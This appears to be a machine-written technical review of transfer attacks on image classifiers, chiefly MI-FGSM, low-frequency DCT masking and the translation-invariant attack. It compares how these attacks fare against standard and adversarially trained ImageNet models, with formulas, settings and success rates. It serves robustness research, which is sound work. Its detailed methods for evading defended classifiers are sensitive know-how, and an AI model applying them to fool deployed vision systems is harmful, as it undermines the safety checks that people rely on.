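# Attacking standard and adversarially trained models with the same transferable adversarial examples

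## What are transferable adversarial examples, standard models and adversarially trained models?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For an image classifier, the alteration is a pattern added to the pixel values, usually too faint for a person to notice. Researchers study such images as a security problem and to measure how robust a classifier is. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an image made to fool one network often fools others that have a different architecture or were trained on different data. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker who cannot see inside a model fool it with an image prepared on another model.

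The attacker prepares the image on the surrogate model and then gives it to the target model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, calls the target the "victim model". A white-box attacker has the target's parameters and gradients, which a black-box attacker lacks. Some black-box attackers can send the target trial inputs and see its outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, calls this case black box with probing and the other black box without probing. Transfer attacks need no probing because the attacker uses full access to the surrogate and no access to the target.

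An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. In the 2017 contest, the best untargeted entry fooled the competing defences about 78% of the time and the best targeted entry about 40%. The team that won both tracks saw no transfer from its targeted examples. Most work that compares standard with adversarially trained target models therefore uses untargeted attacks.

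The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any one pixel value. It prevents the attacker from simply replacing the picture. With the usual ε of 16 on the 0–255 scale, each red, green or blue value may move up or down by 16, about 6% of the range. The attacker may change every value, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) describe robustness under this limit as a standard setting for study rather than a goal in itself, since a real attacker need not respect the limit.

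### From one gradient step to ten

The attacks start from the loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the model's output for image x fits the correct label y less well. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters. An attack raises it by changing the image. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient:

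x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, so every value moves by the full ε. This is the best choice under a budget that applies to each value separately, because changing one value doesn't limit how much the others can change. Close to x the loss is roughly linear, and a perturbation η changes it by about the sum of gᵢηᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel value i. Each term is largest at ηᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), however small gᵢ is. The total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which is εmn for n pixel values with an average absolute gradient of m. Because this rise grows with n, Goodfellow and colleagues argue that images are easy to attack because many tiny changes to pixel values add up to a large change in the loss.

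The linear picture gets worse with distance, and 16 is a long way. An iterative attack takes several short steps and computes a new gradient after each. The iterative version of FGSM, I-FGSM, starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) }

Here α is the step size, and the clipping operation moves any value outside the interval from x − ε to x + ε to the nearest endpoint. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 255. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used a step size of 1 and, at ε = 16, 20 iterations. Later papers mostly used ten iterations (T = 10) with α = ε/T = 1.6.

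I-FGSM fools its surrogate almost every time but transfers poorly. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, put this down to the attack's greed: it follows each local gradient into peaks of the loss that exist only in the surrogate. Their momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

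xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Raw gradients vary considerably in size between iterations, so the method divides each one by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, to put all steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. The method reduces to I-FGSM when μ = 0 and adds up all the normalised gradients so far at the usual setting of μ = 1.0.

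In this example, one pixel value starts at 120, ε is 16, and both attacks run for ten iterations with a step of 1.6. The pixel can therefore take any value from 104 to 136. The gradients below are invented and given in millionths. For simplicity, both attacks receive the same ten gradients, although in a real run the gradients would differ as soon as the two images did.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM value | Running total g | MI-FGSM value |
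|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 121.6 | 4 | 121.6 |
| 2 | +3 | 123.2 | 7 | 123.2 |
| 3 | −2 | 121.6 | 5 | 124.8 |
| 4 | +5 | 123.2 | 10 | 126.4 |
| 5 | +1 | 124.8 | 11 | 128.0 |
| 6 | −3 | 123.2 | 8 | 129.6 |
| 7 | +4 | 124.8 | 12 | 131.2 |
| 8 | +2 | 126.4 | 14 | 132.8 |
| 9 | +3 | 128.0 | 17 | 134.4 |
| 10 | −1 | 126.4 | 16 | 136.0 |

I-FGSM reverses direction three times and ends 6.4 above the start. MI-FGSM's running total never goes negative, so it moves up at every step and uses the whole budget. FGSM would have jumped to 136 in one step, based on the first gradient. In real runs, Dong and colleagues found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with MI-FGSM than with I-FGSM. They add that this steadier path produces a larger perturbation, which may also help transfer.

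Clipping changed nothing in this example because ten steps of 1.6 cannot exceed 16. With a step of 2, the MI-FGSM value would have reached 136 after eight steps, and clipping would have kept it there. The limits of the pixel scale matter more often. For example, a value that starts at 250 and keeps rising reaches 254.8 after three steps. The fourth step would raise it to 256.4, so the attack reduces it to 255.

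### Training on adversarial examples

A standard model is a classifier that has learned from ordinary images only; many papers say "normally trained". An adversarially trained model has also, or instead, learned from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

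min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, and E the average over images and labels. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ that most increases the current model's loss, so it is an attack. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. If the average worst-case loss came close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the model. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate the solution, and how well the training works depends heavily on the attack.

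Mądry and colleagues used a multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which is I-FGSM with a random starting point inside the budget. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for individual test images and found that the final losses were similar, which suggested to them that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more than 64% against transferred ones. This method requires more computation because every training step needs several extra gradients. They did not try it on ImageNet, the far larger collection used in most transfer research.

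Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had used single-step attacks for adversarial training on ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions made in one step against the current network, with a perturbation budget ε drawn at random up to 16. Plain FGSM uses the true label, which a network can learn to infer from the perturbation, so they instead pushed each image towards the class the network rated least likely. Against this one-step attack at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 29.5% for a standard one. Against the iterative form of the same attack it reached only 1.5%, compared with 0.7%, so the training gave almost no protection. They also tried training on iterative examples, which did not help.

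They still expected the network to withstand black-box attackers, because iterative attacks transfer badly, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that this was too optimistic. Single-step training can reach a low loss without making the network robust, because the loss surface can become so sharply curved around each image that one gradient step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. The inner maximisation then fails, and training looks successful although harmful perturbations still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. The single-step network misclassified 26.6% of the one-step examples made with its own gradients, but 40.8% under the most damaging attack that Tramèr and colleagues transferred from other models, which needed no access to the network.

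Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed, so the model in training cannot weaken those examples by changing its own loss surface. For each batch, the procedure randomly picks either the model itself or one of the fixed networks as the source. The examples are still generated in a single step, and the resulting models became more resistant to transferred attacks but remained vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks.

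Papers often test on "defended models", a wider class than adversarially trained models. It includes networks whose input is first cleaned, for example by JPEG compression or a denoising network. Such a network may otherwise be a standard model.

### The usual test

Most results on this subject come from the same protocol. The surrogates are standard ImageNet networks, which also serve as the standard targets. They are Inception v3 and v4 (Inc-v3, Inc-v4), ResNets with 101 or 152 layers (Res-101, Res-152), and the hybrid Inception-ResNet v2 (IncRes-v2). The other targets are four adversarially trained networks from work published in 2016 and 2017. The error rates in the table come from Tramèr and colleagues, and the last column gives the error rate under their most damaging transferred attack, with a perturbation budget of 16 on a 256-level scale.

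| Target | Architecture | Sources of adversarial training examples | Error on clean images | Worst error under transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3adv | Inception v3 | itself | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception v3 | itself, a standard Inception v3, a 50-layer ResNet | 23.6% | 34.0% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception v3 | the same three and a standard Inception-ResNet v2 | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| IncRes-v2ens | Inception-ResNet v2 | itself, a standard Inception v3, a standard Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.2% | 27.0% |

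Each of the four models is a single network. The "ens" refers to the group of models that supplied training examples, and the 3 or 4 is the number of models in that group. The names are easy to misread, and *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) incorrectly describes Inc-v3ens3 as an ensemble of three Inception-v3 networks.

Papers usually test attacks on 1,000 images from the development set of the 2017 contest. Its organisers collected pictures that no public dataset had used, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand, which is why papers call the set "ImageNet-compatible". Dong and colleagues instead drew 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and kept only those that all seven of their models classified correctly. This screening matters because the success rate is the share of adversarial examples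 that the target misclassifies, so an image that the target already gets wrong counts as a success for any attack. The contest images were chosen to be easy, and IncRes-v2ens classified 97.9% of the clean ones correctly, so these errors inflate success rates against that network only slightly.

Recent papers still use this protocol. *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability* (Weng, Luo and Li, 2024) uses the contest images and all four adversarially trained targets. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) and *IDATA* (2026) report results on the same four networks, and *IDATA* also tests newer architectures and defences that purify the input. This makes results easy to compare across a decade, but much of what the field knows about "adversarially trained models" comes from four networks trained on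 single-step adversarial examples.

On this test, transferable examples fooled the adversarially trained model much less often than the standard one. With Inc-v3 as the surrogate, Dong and colleagues' I-FGSM examples fooled Inc-v3 itself every time, the standard model Inc-v4 22.8% of the time, and the adversarially trained Inc-v3ens3 7.5% of the time. Adding momentum roughly doubled the last two rates, to 48.8% and 15.1%.

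An attacker without access to the target model may not know whether it is standard or adversarially trained. Both kinds are in circulation. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ran its attacks against 68 undefended and 17 defended ImageNet models. Attacks in the 2017 contest faced the same difficulty, since each had to use the same images against every submitted defence. The winning untargeted attack had the highest average score but succeeded only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best. The runner-up's average was half a percentage point lower, but it succeeded at least 34.1% of the time against every defence. Momentum helped against both kinds of model, but Weng and colleagues found that one form of their attack did better against standard models and another against adversarially trained ones. Using more iterations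 for one form left fewer for the other. The attacker can submit only one image, and so wants a single perturbation that works on both kinds of model.

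## Why do adversarially trained models resist perturbations that fool standard ones?

The best-tested explanation is that standard and adversarially trained models depend on different spatial frequencies, which measure how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. A clear sky or the broad outline of a dog has a low frequency, while fur, sharp edges and camera noise have a high one. On this account, ordinary attacks put most of their perturbation into the higher frequencies, where adversarial training gives most of its protection. A competing explanation is that the two kinds of model base their predictions on different regions of the image.

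### Splitting an image into frequencies

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites pixel values as a sum of cosine waves. For a row of d pixel values x₀ to x_d₋₁, the weight of wave k is

vₖ = cₖ · Σⱼ xⱼ · cos( πk(2j + 1) / 2d )

where cₖ is a scaling constant. Wave 0 is flat and records the average of the row, and each higher k fits another half-cycle into it. The inverse transform (IDCT) adds the weighted waves together and recovers the pixels exactly. Anyone who sets some of the weights to zero before this last step removes those frequencies from the row.

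The table applies the transform to two perturbations of a row of four pixels. Both use a full budget of 16 on every pixel.

| Perturbation | Wave 0 | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +16, +16, −16, −16 | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | −12.2 |
| +16, −16, +16, −16 | 0 | 12.2 | 0 | 29.6 |

These patterns are equally large under the perturbation budget, but the first is mostly low-frequency and the second is mostly high-frequency. A filter that keeps only waves 0 and 1 turns the first into +19.3, +8.0, −8.0, −19.3, which is still a strong step from light to dark. It reduces the second to +8.0, +3.3, −3.3, −8.0.

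Each wave in a two-dimensional image has a vertical frequency i and a horizontal frequency j, so one colour channel of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 components. The lowest frequencies are in one corner of the grid of components. Some studies instead use the Fourier transform, which splits the image into slightly different waves. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies.

### What standard models respond to

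Standard models can classify images from detail that people barely see. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was above 50% on images that kept only high frequencies, which looked almost blank, and above 30% on images that kept only the lowest frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour.

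The same team then measured which frequencies cause errors in a trained model. They added a single wave of fixed strength to each test image and recorded the error rate for every frequency in turn. On CIFAR-10, the standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained model resisted the high-frequency waves far better and the lowest-frequency waves somewhat worse. The results were similar for random noise. When the team confined the noise to the very lowest frequencies, the standard model's error rate was less than half the adversarially trained model's.

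This trade-off also appears with ordinary image corruption. Adversarial training raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with impulse noise, which is mostly high-frequency, from 54% to 69%. But it lowered accuracy on foggy images, where the change is mostly low-frequency, from 90% to 73%. About half of that loss may not be specific to fog, since accuracy on clean images also fell, from 96% to 87%.

Yin and colleagues ran PGD against both CIFAR-10 models. The perturbations for the standard model were spread about evenly over the frequencies, which put most of the perturbation outside the low-frequency corner because that corner holds few of the components. The perturbations for the adversarially trained model were concentrated at low frequencies, as one would expect if its remaining weaknesses lay there. The team's explanation is that photographs carry most of their content in the low frequencies,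 so a model loses less by learning to ignore the high ones. They did not test an adversarially trained model on ImageNet, but their ImageNet model trained with random Gaussian noise showed the same trade-off, gaining robustness at high frequencies and losing it at low ones.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* that relying on high frequencies makes a model fragile. Removing the high frequencies from a photograph usually leaves it looking the same to a person, so if the removal changes the model's answer, it is itself an adversarial perturbation. A model that classifies the original correctly but the filtered version incorrectly is therefore not robust on that image, provided the perturbation budget is large enough to allow the filtering. They show eight CIFAR-10 test images on which a standard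 ResNet-18 failed in this way. The model also classified the high-frequency part correctly on its own, although a person can hardly make it out.

Those eight images are selected examples, and low frequencies are far more informative overall. When Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low-frequency part of each image, accuracy on the original test images was between 62% and 77%, depending on the cut-off. Networks trained on only the high-frequency part reached between 9% and 20%, and random guessing gives 10%. An adversarially trained network mostly did not respond to high frequencies, except at the lowest cut-off, where it responded to content that the standard network did not. But at that cut-off, the "high-frequency" part includes the middle of the range.

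Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, conclude that small distortions fool a model because it relies on high-frequency features, and that adversarially trained models are more robust because they associate labels more strongly with low-frequency ones. But several studies have found that convolutional networks are sensitive to low frequencies, which Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, trace to the frequency content of natural images. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, took the Fourier transform of each model's input gradient and found that the frequencies that matter most depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. A safer claim is that adversarial training moves a model's weaknesses towards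 lower frequencies, compared with standard models, which have weaknesses at nearly all frequencies.

A defence therefore can't make a standard model robust just by removing high frequencies. Yin and colleagues say this is why we shouldn't expect JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, to stop an attacker who searches the remaining frequencies.

### Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies

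If adversarial training protects mainly against higher frequencies, an attack restricted to lower ones should succeed. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, had already suspected that denoising defences leave low frequencies untouched. They studied attacks that query the target, and one of their targeted attacks needed half as many queries when it searched only low-frequency perturbations. This could be because low frequencies are useful in themselves, or because any restriction leaves the attack fewer directions to search.

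Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They took MI-FGSM, the momentum attack, and passed the perturbation δ through a frequency mask:

FreqMask(δ) = IDCT( Mask( DCT(δ) ) )

The mask sets some DCT weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The attack follows the gradient of J(x + FreqMask(δ), y) with respect to δ, so it optimises only the frequencies the mask keeps. The four masks below keep the same number of components. At the main setting, n = 128, each mask keeps 128² of the 299² components in each colour channel, or about 18%.

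| Mask | What it keeps at n = 128 |
|---|---|
| DCT_Low | the block of 128 × 128 lowest frequencies |
| DCT_High | the highest frequencies, outside a low-frequency block of about 270 × 270 |
| DCT_Mid | a middle band, with equal numbers of components removed below and above it |
| DCT_Random | rows and columns of frequencies picked at random, averaged over three draws |

DCT_Low beat the other three masks in every setting, and the other three generally did worse than an attack with no mask. All four masks keep the same number of components, so all four should have helped if a smaller search space were the cause. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking it and then enlarging it, also removes high frequencies, and both gave the same pattern as DCT_Low. Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison with n at 256, 64 and 32, which correspond to 73%, 5% and 1% of the components.

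For the transfer tests they used the 1,000 development images of the 2017 contest, a budget of 16, and either one or ten iterations. They made the perturbations on four surrogates or groups of surrogates:

- Cln_1 is the standard model Inc-v3.
- Cln_3 combines the standard models Inc-v3, Inc-v4 and Res-101.
- Adv_1 is the adversarially trained Inc-v3adv.
- Adv_3 combines Inc-v3adv, Inc-v3ens3 and a third Inception network from ensemble adversarial training.

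The standard target was NasNet, a large network whose architecture came from an automated search. The adversarially trained target was EnsAdv, which other papers call IncRes-v2ens. D1 to D4 are the same network, each with the preprocessing from one of the four best defences in the 2017 contest. D1 uses a trained denoiser, D2 random resizing and padding, D3 a set of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations, and D4 a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

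The table gives the success rates in per cent after ten iterations, first without a mask and then with DCT_Low at n = 128.

| Surrogate | NasNet | EnsAdv | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cln_1 | 30 → 27 | 9 → 18 | 7.3 → 18 | 9 → 18 | 11 → 21 | 12 → 16 |
| Cln_3 | 70 → 65 | 18 → 46 | 21 → 48 | 20 → 43 | 20 → 46 | 24 → 43 |
| Adv_1 | 7.9 → 39 | 7.8 → 37 | 4.1 → 36 | 6.1 → 34 | 8.6 → 37 | 8.4 → 35 |
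| Adv_3 | 19 → 62 | 13 → 60 | 5.8 → 60 | 13 → 55 | 16 → 54 | 18 → 59 |

For an attacker who faces both kinds of target, the most important result is in the two rows with standard surrogates, where the mask helped against the adversarially trained model more than it hurt against the standard one. With Cln_3 as the surrogate, the mask raised success against EnsAdv from 18% to 46% and lowered it against NasNet from 70% to 65%. With a single iteration, success rose from 12% to 21% against EnsAdv and fell from 33% to 28% against NasNet.

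When the surrogate was adversarially trained, the mask helped against every target, including the standard one. With Adv_3 as the surrogate, success against NasNet rose from 19% to 62%. The mask therefore fails to help only when both surrogate and target are standard. Sharma and colleagues explain this by the weaknesses that models share. Standard models share weaknesses across the whole frequency range, so a mask keeps the attack from exploiting some of them, while a standard and a defended model share weaknesses mainly at low frequencies.

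White-box tests fit this interpretation. Low-frequency attacks did about equally well against NasNet and EnsAdv, while the unrestricted attack did much worse against EnsAdv than against NasNet. For EnsAdv, the low-frequency mask helped when the attack had only one iteration. With ten iterations, the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently, and the mask could only limit it.

The preprocessing steps added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations. Perturbations made directly on EnsAdv with the low-frequency mask fooled D1, the contest's winning defence, as often as they fooled EnsAdv without the denoiser. The transfer results were similar. In the Cln_3 row, low-frequency perturbations had a success rate of 43% to 48% against D1 to D4 and 46% against EnsAdv alone.

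Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended models are "roughly as vulnerable" to low-frequency perturbations as standard ones. That is close to true for adversarially trained surrogates, where NasNet and EnsAdv differ by two points. It is less true for standard surrogates such as Cln_3, where low-frequency perturbations narrowed the gap between the two targets from 52 points to 19. Frequency therefore explains much of the resistance to attacks from Cln_3 but leaves a good part unexplained. Targeted attacks are also an exception, because even low-frequency ones failed to transfer to the defended models.

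### Why the low frequencies stay exposed

The experiment does not settle why adversarial training leaves this gap. Sharma and colleagues suggest that robustness at low frequencies may be intrinsically hard to achieve, or that the training may rarely include low-frequency perturbations. The second explanation seems plausible because, according to a blog post by RBC Borealis, the laboratory behind the paper, the usual search methods almost exclusively find high-frequency perturbations. A model trained on the output of these methods therefore rarely sees any other kind.

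Yin and colleagues studied random noise rather than attacks, training a CIFAR-10 model on noise with the same frequency profile as fog. The model became more robust to low-frequency waves, which suggests that training can improve robustness in this range. But its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. Because the noise and the fog share a frequency profile, the team takes this as a sign that frequency alone does not predict what training will protect against. They suspect that low frequencies are harder to defend because they hold most of the image's content, so a model cannot simply ignore them.

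### Visibility and CIFAR-10

Low-frequency perturbations are easier to see. At a budget of 16, Sharma and colleagues judged the unrestricted perturbations imperceptible, but those with n = 128 or less were visible. People could still recognise the object, so the images count as adversarial examples under the usual rule. But the shared ε makes the comparison look more even than it is, because some of the gain against defended models comes from a change that a viewer would notice. The gain might shrink if the budget limited visibility instead of the largest pixel change. The team concluded that the largest pixel change is a poor measure of what people perceive.

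The effect was also absent on CIFAR-10. Against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 8, success fell as the mask became narrower:

| Lowest frequencies kept (of 32 × 32) | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained surrogate | Transfer from a standard surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
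| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The last column is nearly flat because adversarial examples transferred from a standard surrogate added little to the network's 12.9% error rate on clean images.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the absence of a low-frequency gap on CIFAR-10 to image size, arguing that 32-by-32-pixel images have too narrow a range of frequencies. But the CIFAR-10 network was trained on multi-step PGD examples and the ImageNet targets on single-step ones, so better adversarial training may have closed the gap. Because image size and training quality changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects, which leaves open whether the finding extends to stronger ImageNet models.

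Perturbation size may explain why the CIFAR-10 result also appears to conflict with the single-wave tests of Yin and colleagues, in which adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 model worse at the lowest frequencies. Yin's team added waves with a Euclidean norm of 4 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget of 8 gives a norm of only about 1.7 on that scale. A model may well withstand small low-frequency attacks and still fail under larger low-frequency disturbances.

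### Different regions of the image

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* that an attack fits its perturbation closely to the image regions that matter to the surrogate, so the perturbation loses its effect on a target that relies on different regions. They compared models using class activation mapping, which draws a heat map of how much each part of an image contributes to the predicted class. Three standard models, Inc-v3, IncRes-v2 and a 152-layer ResNet, had similar maps, while the maps of four defended models, including an adversarially trained one, highlighted other areas. They suggest that the regions differ because the defended models either trained on different data or transform the image before classifying it.

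The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the frequency account. It consists of example heat maps, with no measurement of how much the regions overlap and no experiment that moves a perturbation from one region to another. The sign step also complicates the argument, because it already moves every pixel, including those in the regions that matter to the target. The perturbation in those regions may lack a useful pattern, since the signs of the surrogate's gradient give little information about which direction would harm another model where that gradient is close to zero.

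The frequency and location accounts lead to different predictions. If frequency is decisive, a low-frequency perturbation should fool defended models better than a high-frequency one with the same number of components, as happened in the mask experiments. If location is decisive, models with similar heat maps should share adversarial examples whatever the frequency, and transfer should improve when the attack is fitted to the target's regions. The location account doesn't directly explain why DCT_Low should beat DCT_High. One could add that a low-frequency wave covers a wide area and so depends less on the exact region, but that explanation relies largely on frequency.

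The two explanations could both be true, however. A model that relies on low-frequency features, such as overall shape, will probably have a different heat map from one that relies on fine texture. If so, the shift in frequencies would cause the shift in regions. The translation-invariant attack that Dong and colleagues built on their explanation doesn't separate the two either, because it smooths the surrogate's gradient, which also removes high frequencies. A decisive test would change a perturbation's location while keeping its frequency content fixed, or the reverse, but neither paper ran one.

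### Frequency in recent attacks

Recent work has moved away from the simple rule that low frequencies are better, showing that attacks can benefit from high-frequency information when selecting which features to disrupt. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that estimate which internal features of the surrogate matter and then disrupt them. Adding random noise to the high frequencies of the images used for this estimate improved transfer from Inc-v3 to seven other models, and transfer improved further as the noisy range grew from a block of 40 by 40 frequencies to one of 240 by 240. This doesn't contradict the mask experiment, because the noise affected only the choice of features and not the frequencies of the final perturbation.

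Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, tested attacks on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers that is newer than the four usual targets. They argue that it remains unclear whether and how attacks should rely on particular frequencies. Their method describes a perturbation with Gabor frames, which are sets of overlapping wave patterns. Each pattern has a frequency and is confined to a patch of the image, whereas a DCT wave extends across the whole image. They report high success, including transfer to architectures that the attack had not used, and credit it to perturbations that follow the image's structure in both frequency and position. That would fit a combination of the frequency and location accounts. The method also limits the perturbation by a weighted norm instead of the largest pixel change, so its success rates are not directly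 comparable with those at ε = 16.

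## How does the attack objective favour one kind of target over the other?

Each step of an attack follows the gradient of a chosen quantity, and that choice determines which of the surrogate's weaknesses the perturbation exploits. The loss is only one part of it. Many transfer attacks compute a gradient of the form

W ∗ ∇ₓ L( f(T(x)), y )

and then apply momentum and the sign step as before. Here f is the surrogate, T a transformation of the input, L the loss and W a filter on the gradient. An attacker can change any of these, and can also take L from features inside the network instead of its final output. MI-FGSM uses no transformation and no filter, and its loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives the correct label.

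Changing the input alone can favour standard models. The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation. In tests by Dong and colleagues with Inc-v3 as the surrogate, DIM raised average success against three standard models from 44% to 67%, but only from 16% to 21% against the adversarially trained Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens.

### The translation-invariant attack

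The translation-invariant attack (TI) comes from the explanation that standard and defended models look at different regions of an image. Dong and colleagues wanted a perturbation that depends less on exact positions, so they looked for one that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once:

maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J( Tᵢⱼ(x_adv), y ), with every pixel change between −ε and +ε

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j pixels along the other, where i and j range from −k to k, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the shifted copy. With k = 7 there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, so a direct calculation needs 225 gradients at every step.

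Dong and colleagues reduce this to one. By the chain rule, the gradient for a shifted copy is the gradient at the shifted image, moved back by the same number of pixels. They then assume that a small shift hardly changes the gradient, so the gradient at the original image can stand in for all 225. What remains is a weighted average of shifted versions of a single gradient, which is a convolution with a kernel W made of the weights. The momentum version changes only MI-FGSM's running total, which becomes

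gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (W ∗ ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) / ‖W ∗ ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

With a 1 × 1 kernel, the attack is the same as MI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues compared a uniform kernel with two kernels whose weights fall with distance from the centre, one linear and one Gaussian. The uniform kernel did worse in the iterative attacks, and they chose the Gaussian one.

The assumption is less well founded than it looks. If a network were exactly translation-invariant, its gradient would shift with the image, and shifting it back would always give the original gradient. All 225 gradients would then be identical, so averaging them would change nothing. Dong and colleagues support the assumption by showing that the loss varies little over shifts of up to 10 pixels, but similar losses do not imply similar gradients at fixed pixel positions. It is safer to describe the method as smoothing the gradient than as closely approximating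 the average over shifted images.

Smoothing is a low-pass filter. Convolution replaces each gradient entry with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so a pattern that rises and falls several times within the kernel's width largely cancels out, while a slower one remains. The example below applies the linear kernel for shifts of one pixel, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, to an invented row of gradients that repeats every four pixels. The row is the sum of a weak slow pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) and a strong fast one (+3, −3, +3, −3).

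| Pixel | Gradient | Sign without kernel | Smoothed gradient | Sign with kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | + | +0.5 | + |
| 2 | −2 | − | +0.5 | + |
| 3 | +2 | + | −0.5 | − |
| 4 | −4 | − | −0.5 | − |

Without the kernel, the signs follow the fast pattern. The kernel removes that pattern and halves the slow one, but the sign step then restores the slow pattern to full strength. The attack therefore uses its whole perturbation budget on a direction that had little influence before. The low-frequency masks produced the same kind of shift, which offers a simpler explanation for TI's success than the one that motivated the method.

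### What smoothing gains and costs

TI with the 15 × 15 kernel raised success against every defended model that Dong and colleagues tested. Their strongest version combined TI with DIM and four standard surrogates. It fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for DIM alone.

They chose the kernel size by testing lengths from 1 to 21 on five defences. Success rates rose until the length reached about 15, then levelled off. The test included no standard targets. For those, they used a 7 × 7 kernel because, they argued, standard models already rely on similar regions. The table shows success rates (%) with Inc-v3 as the surrogate.

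| Target | Type | Kernel | MI-FGSM | With TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v4 | standard | 7 × 7 | 47.1 | 52.4 |
| IncRes-v2 | standard | 7 × 7 | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-152 (v2) | standard | 7 × 7 | 38.7 | 41.1 |
| VGG-16 | standard | 7 × 7 | 50.3 | 63.4 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | adversarially trained | 15 × 15 | 20.5 | 35.8 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | adversarially trained | 15 × 15 | 17.4 | 35.1 |
| IncRes-v2ens | adversarially trained | 15 × 15 | 9.5 | 25.8 |

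Light smoothing therefore does not reduce attack success against standard targets here, and it helps a good deal against VGG-16, an older and simpler network. But the gains were less reliable when Dong and colleagues added TI to DIM. When the examples were made on a 152-layer ResNet, for example, success against Inc-v4 fell from 77.8% to 73.9%. The larger problem is that the two halves of the table report results for different images, while an attacker who does not know the target must pick one kernel.

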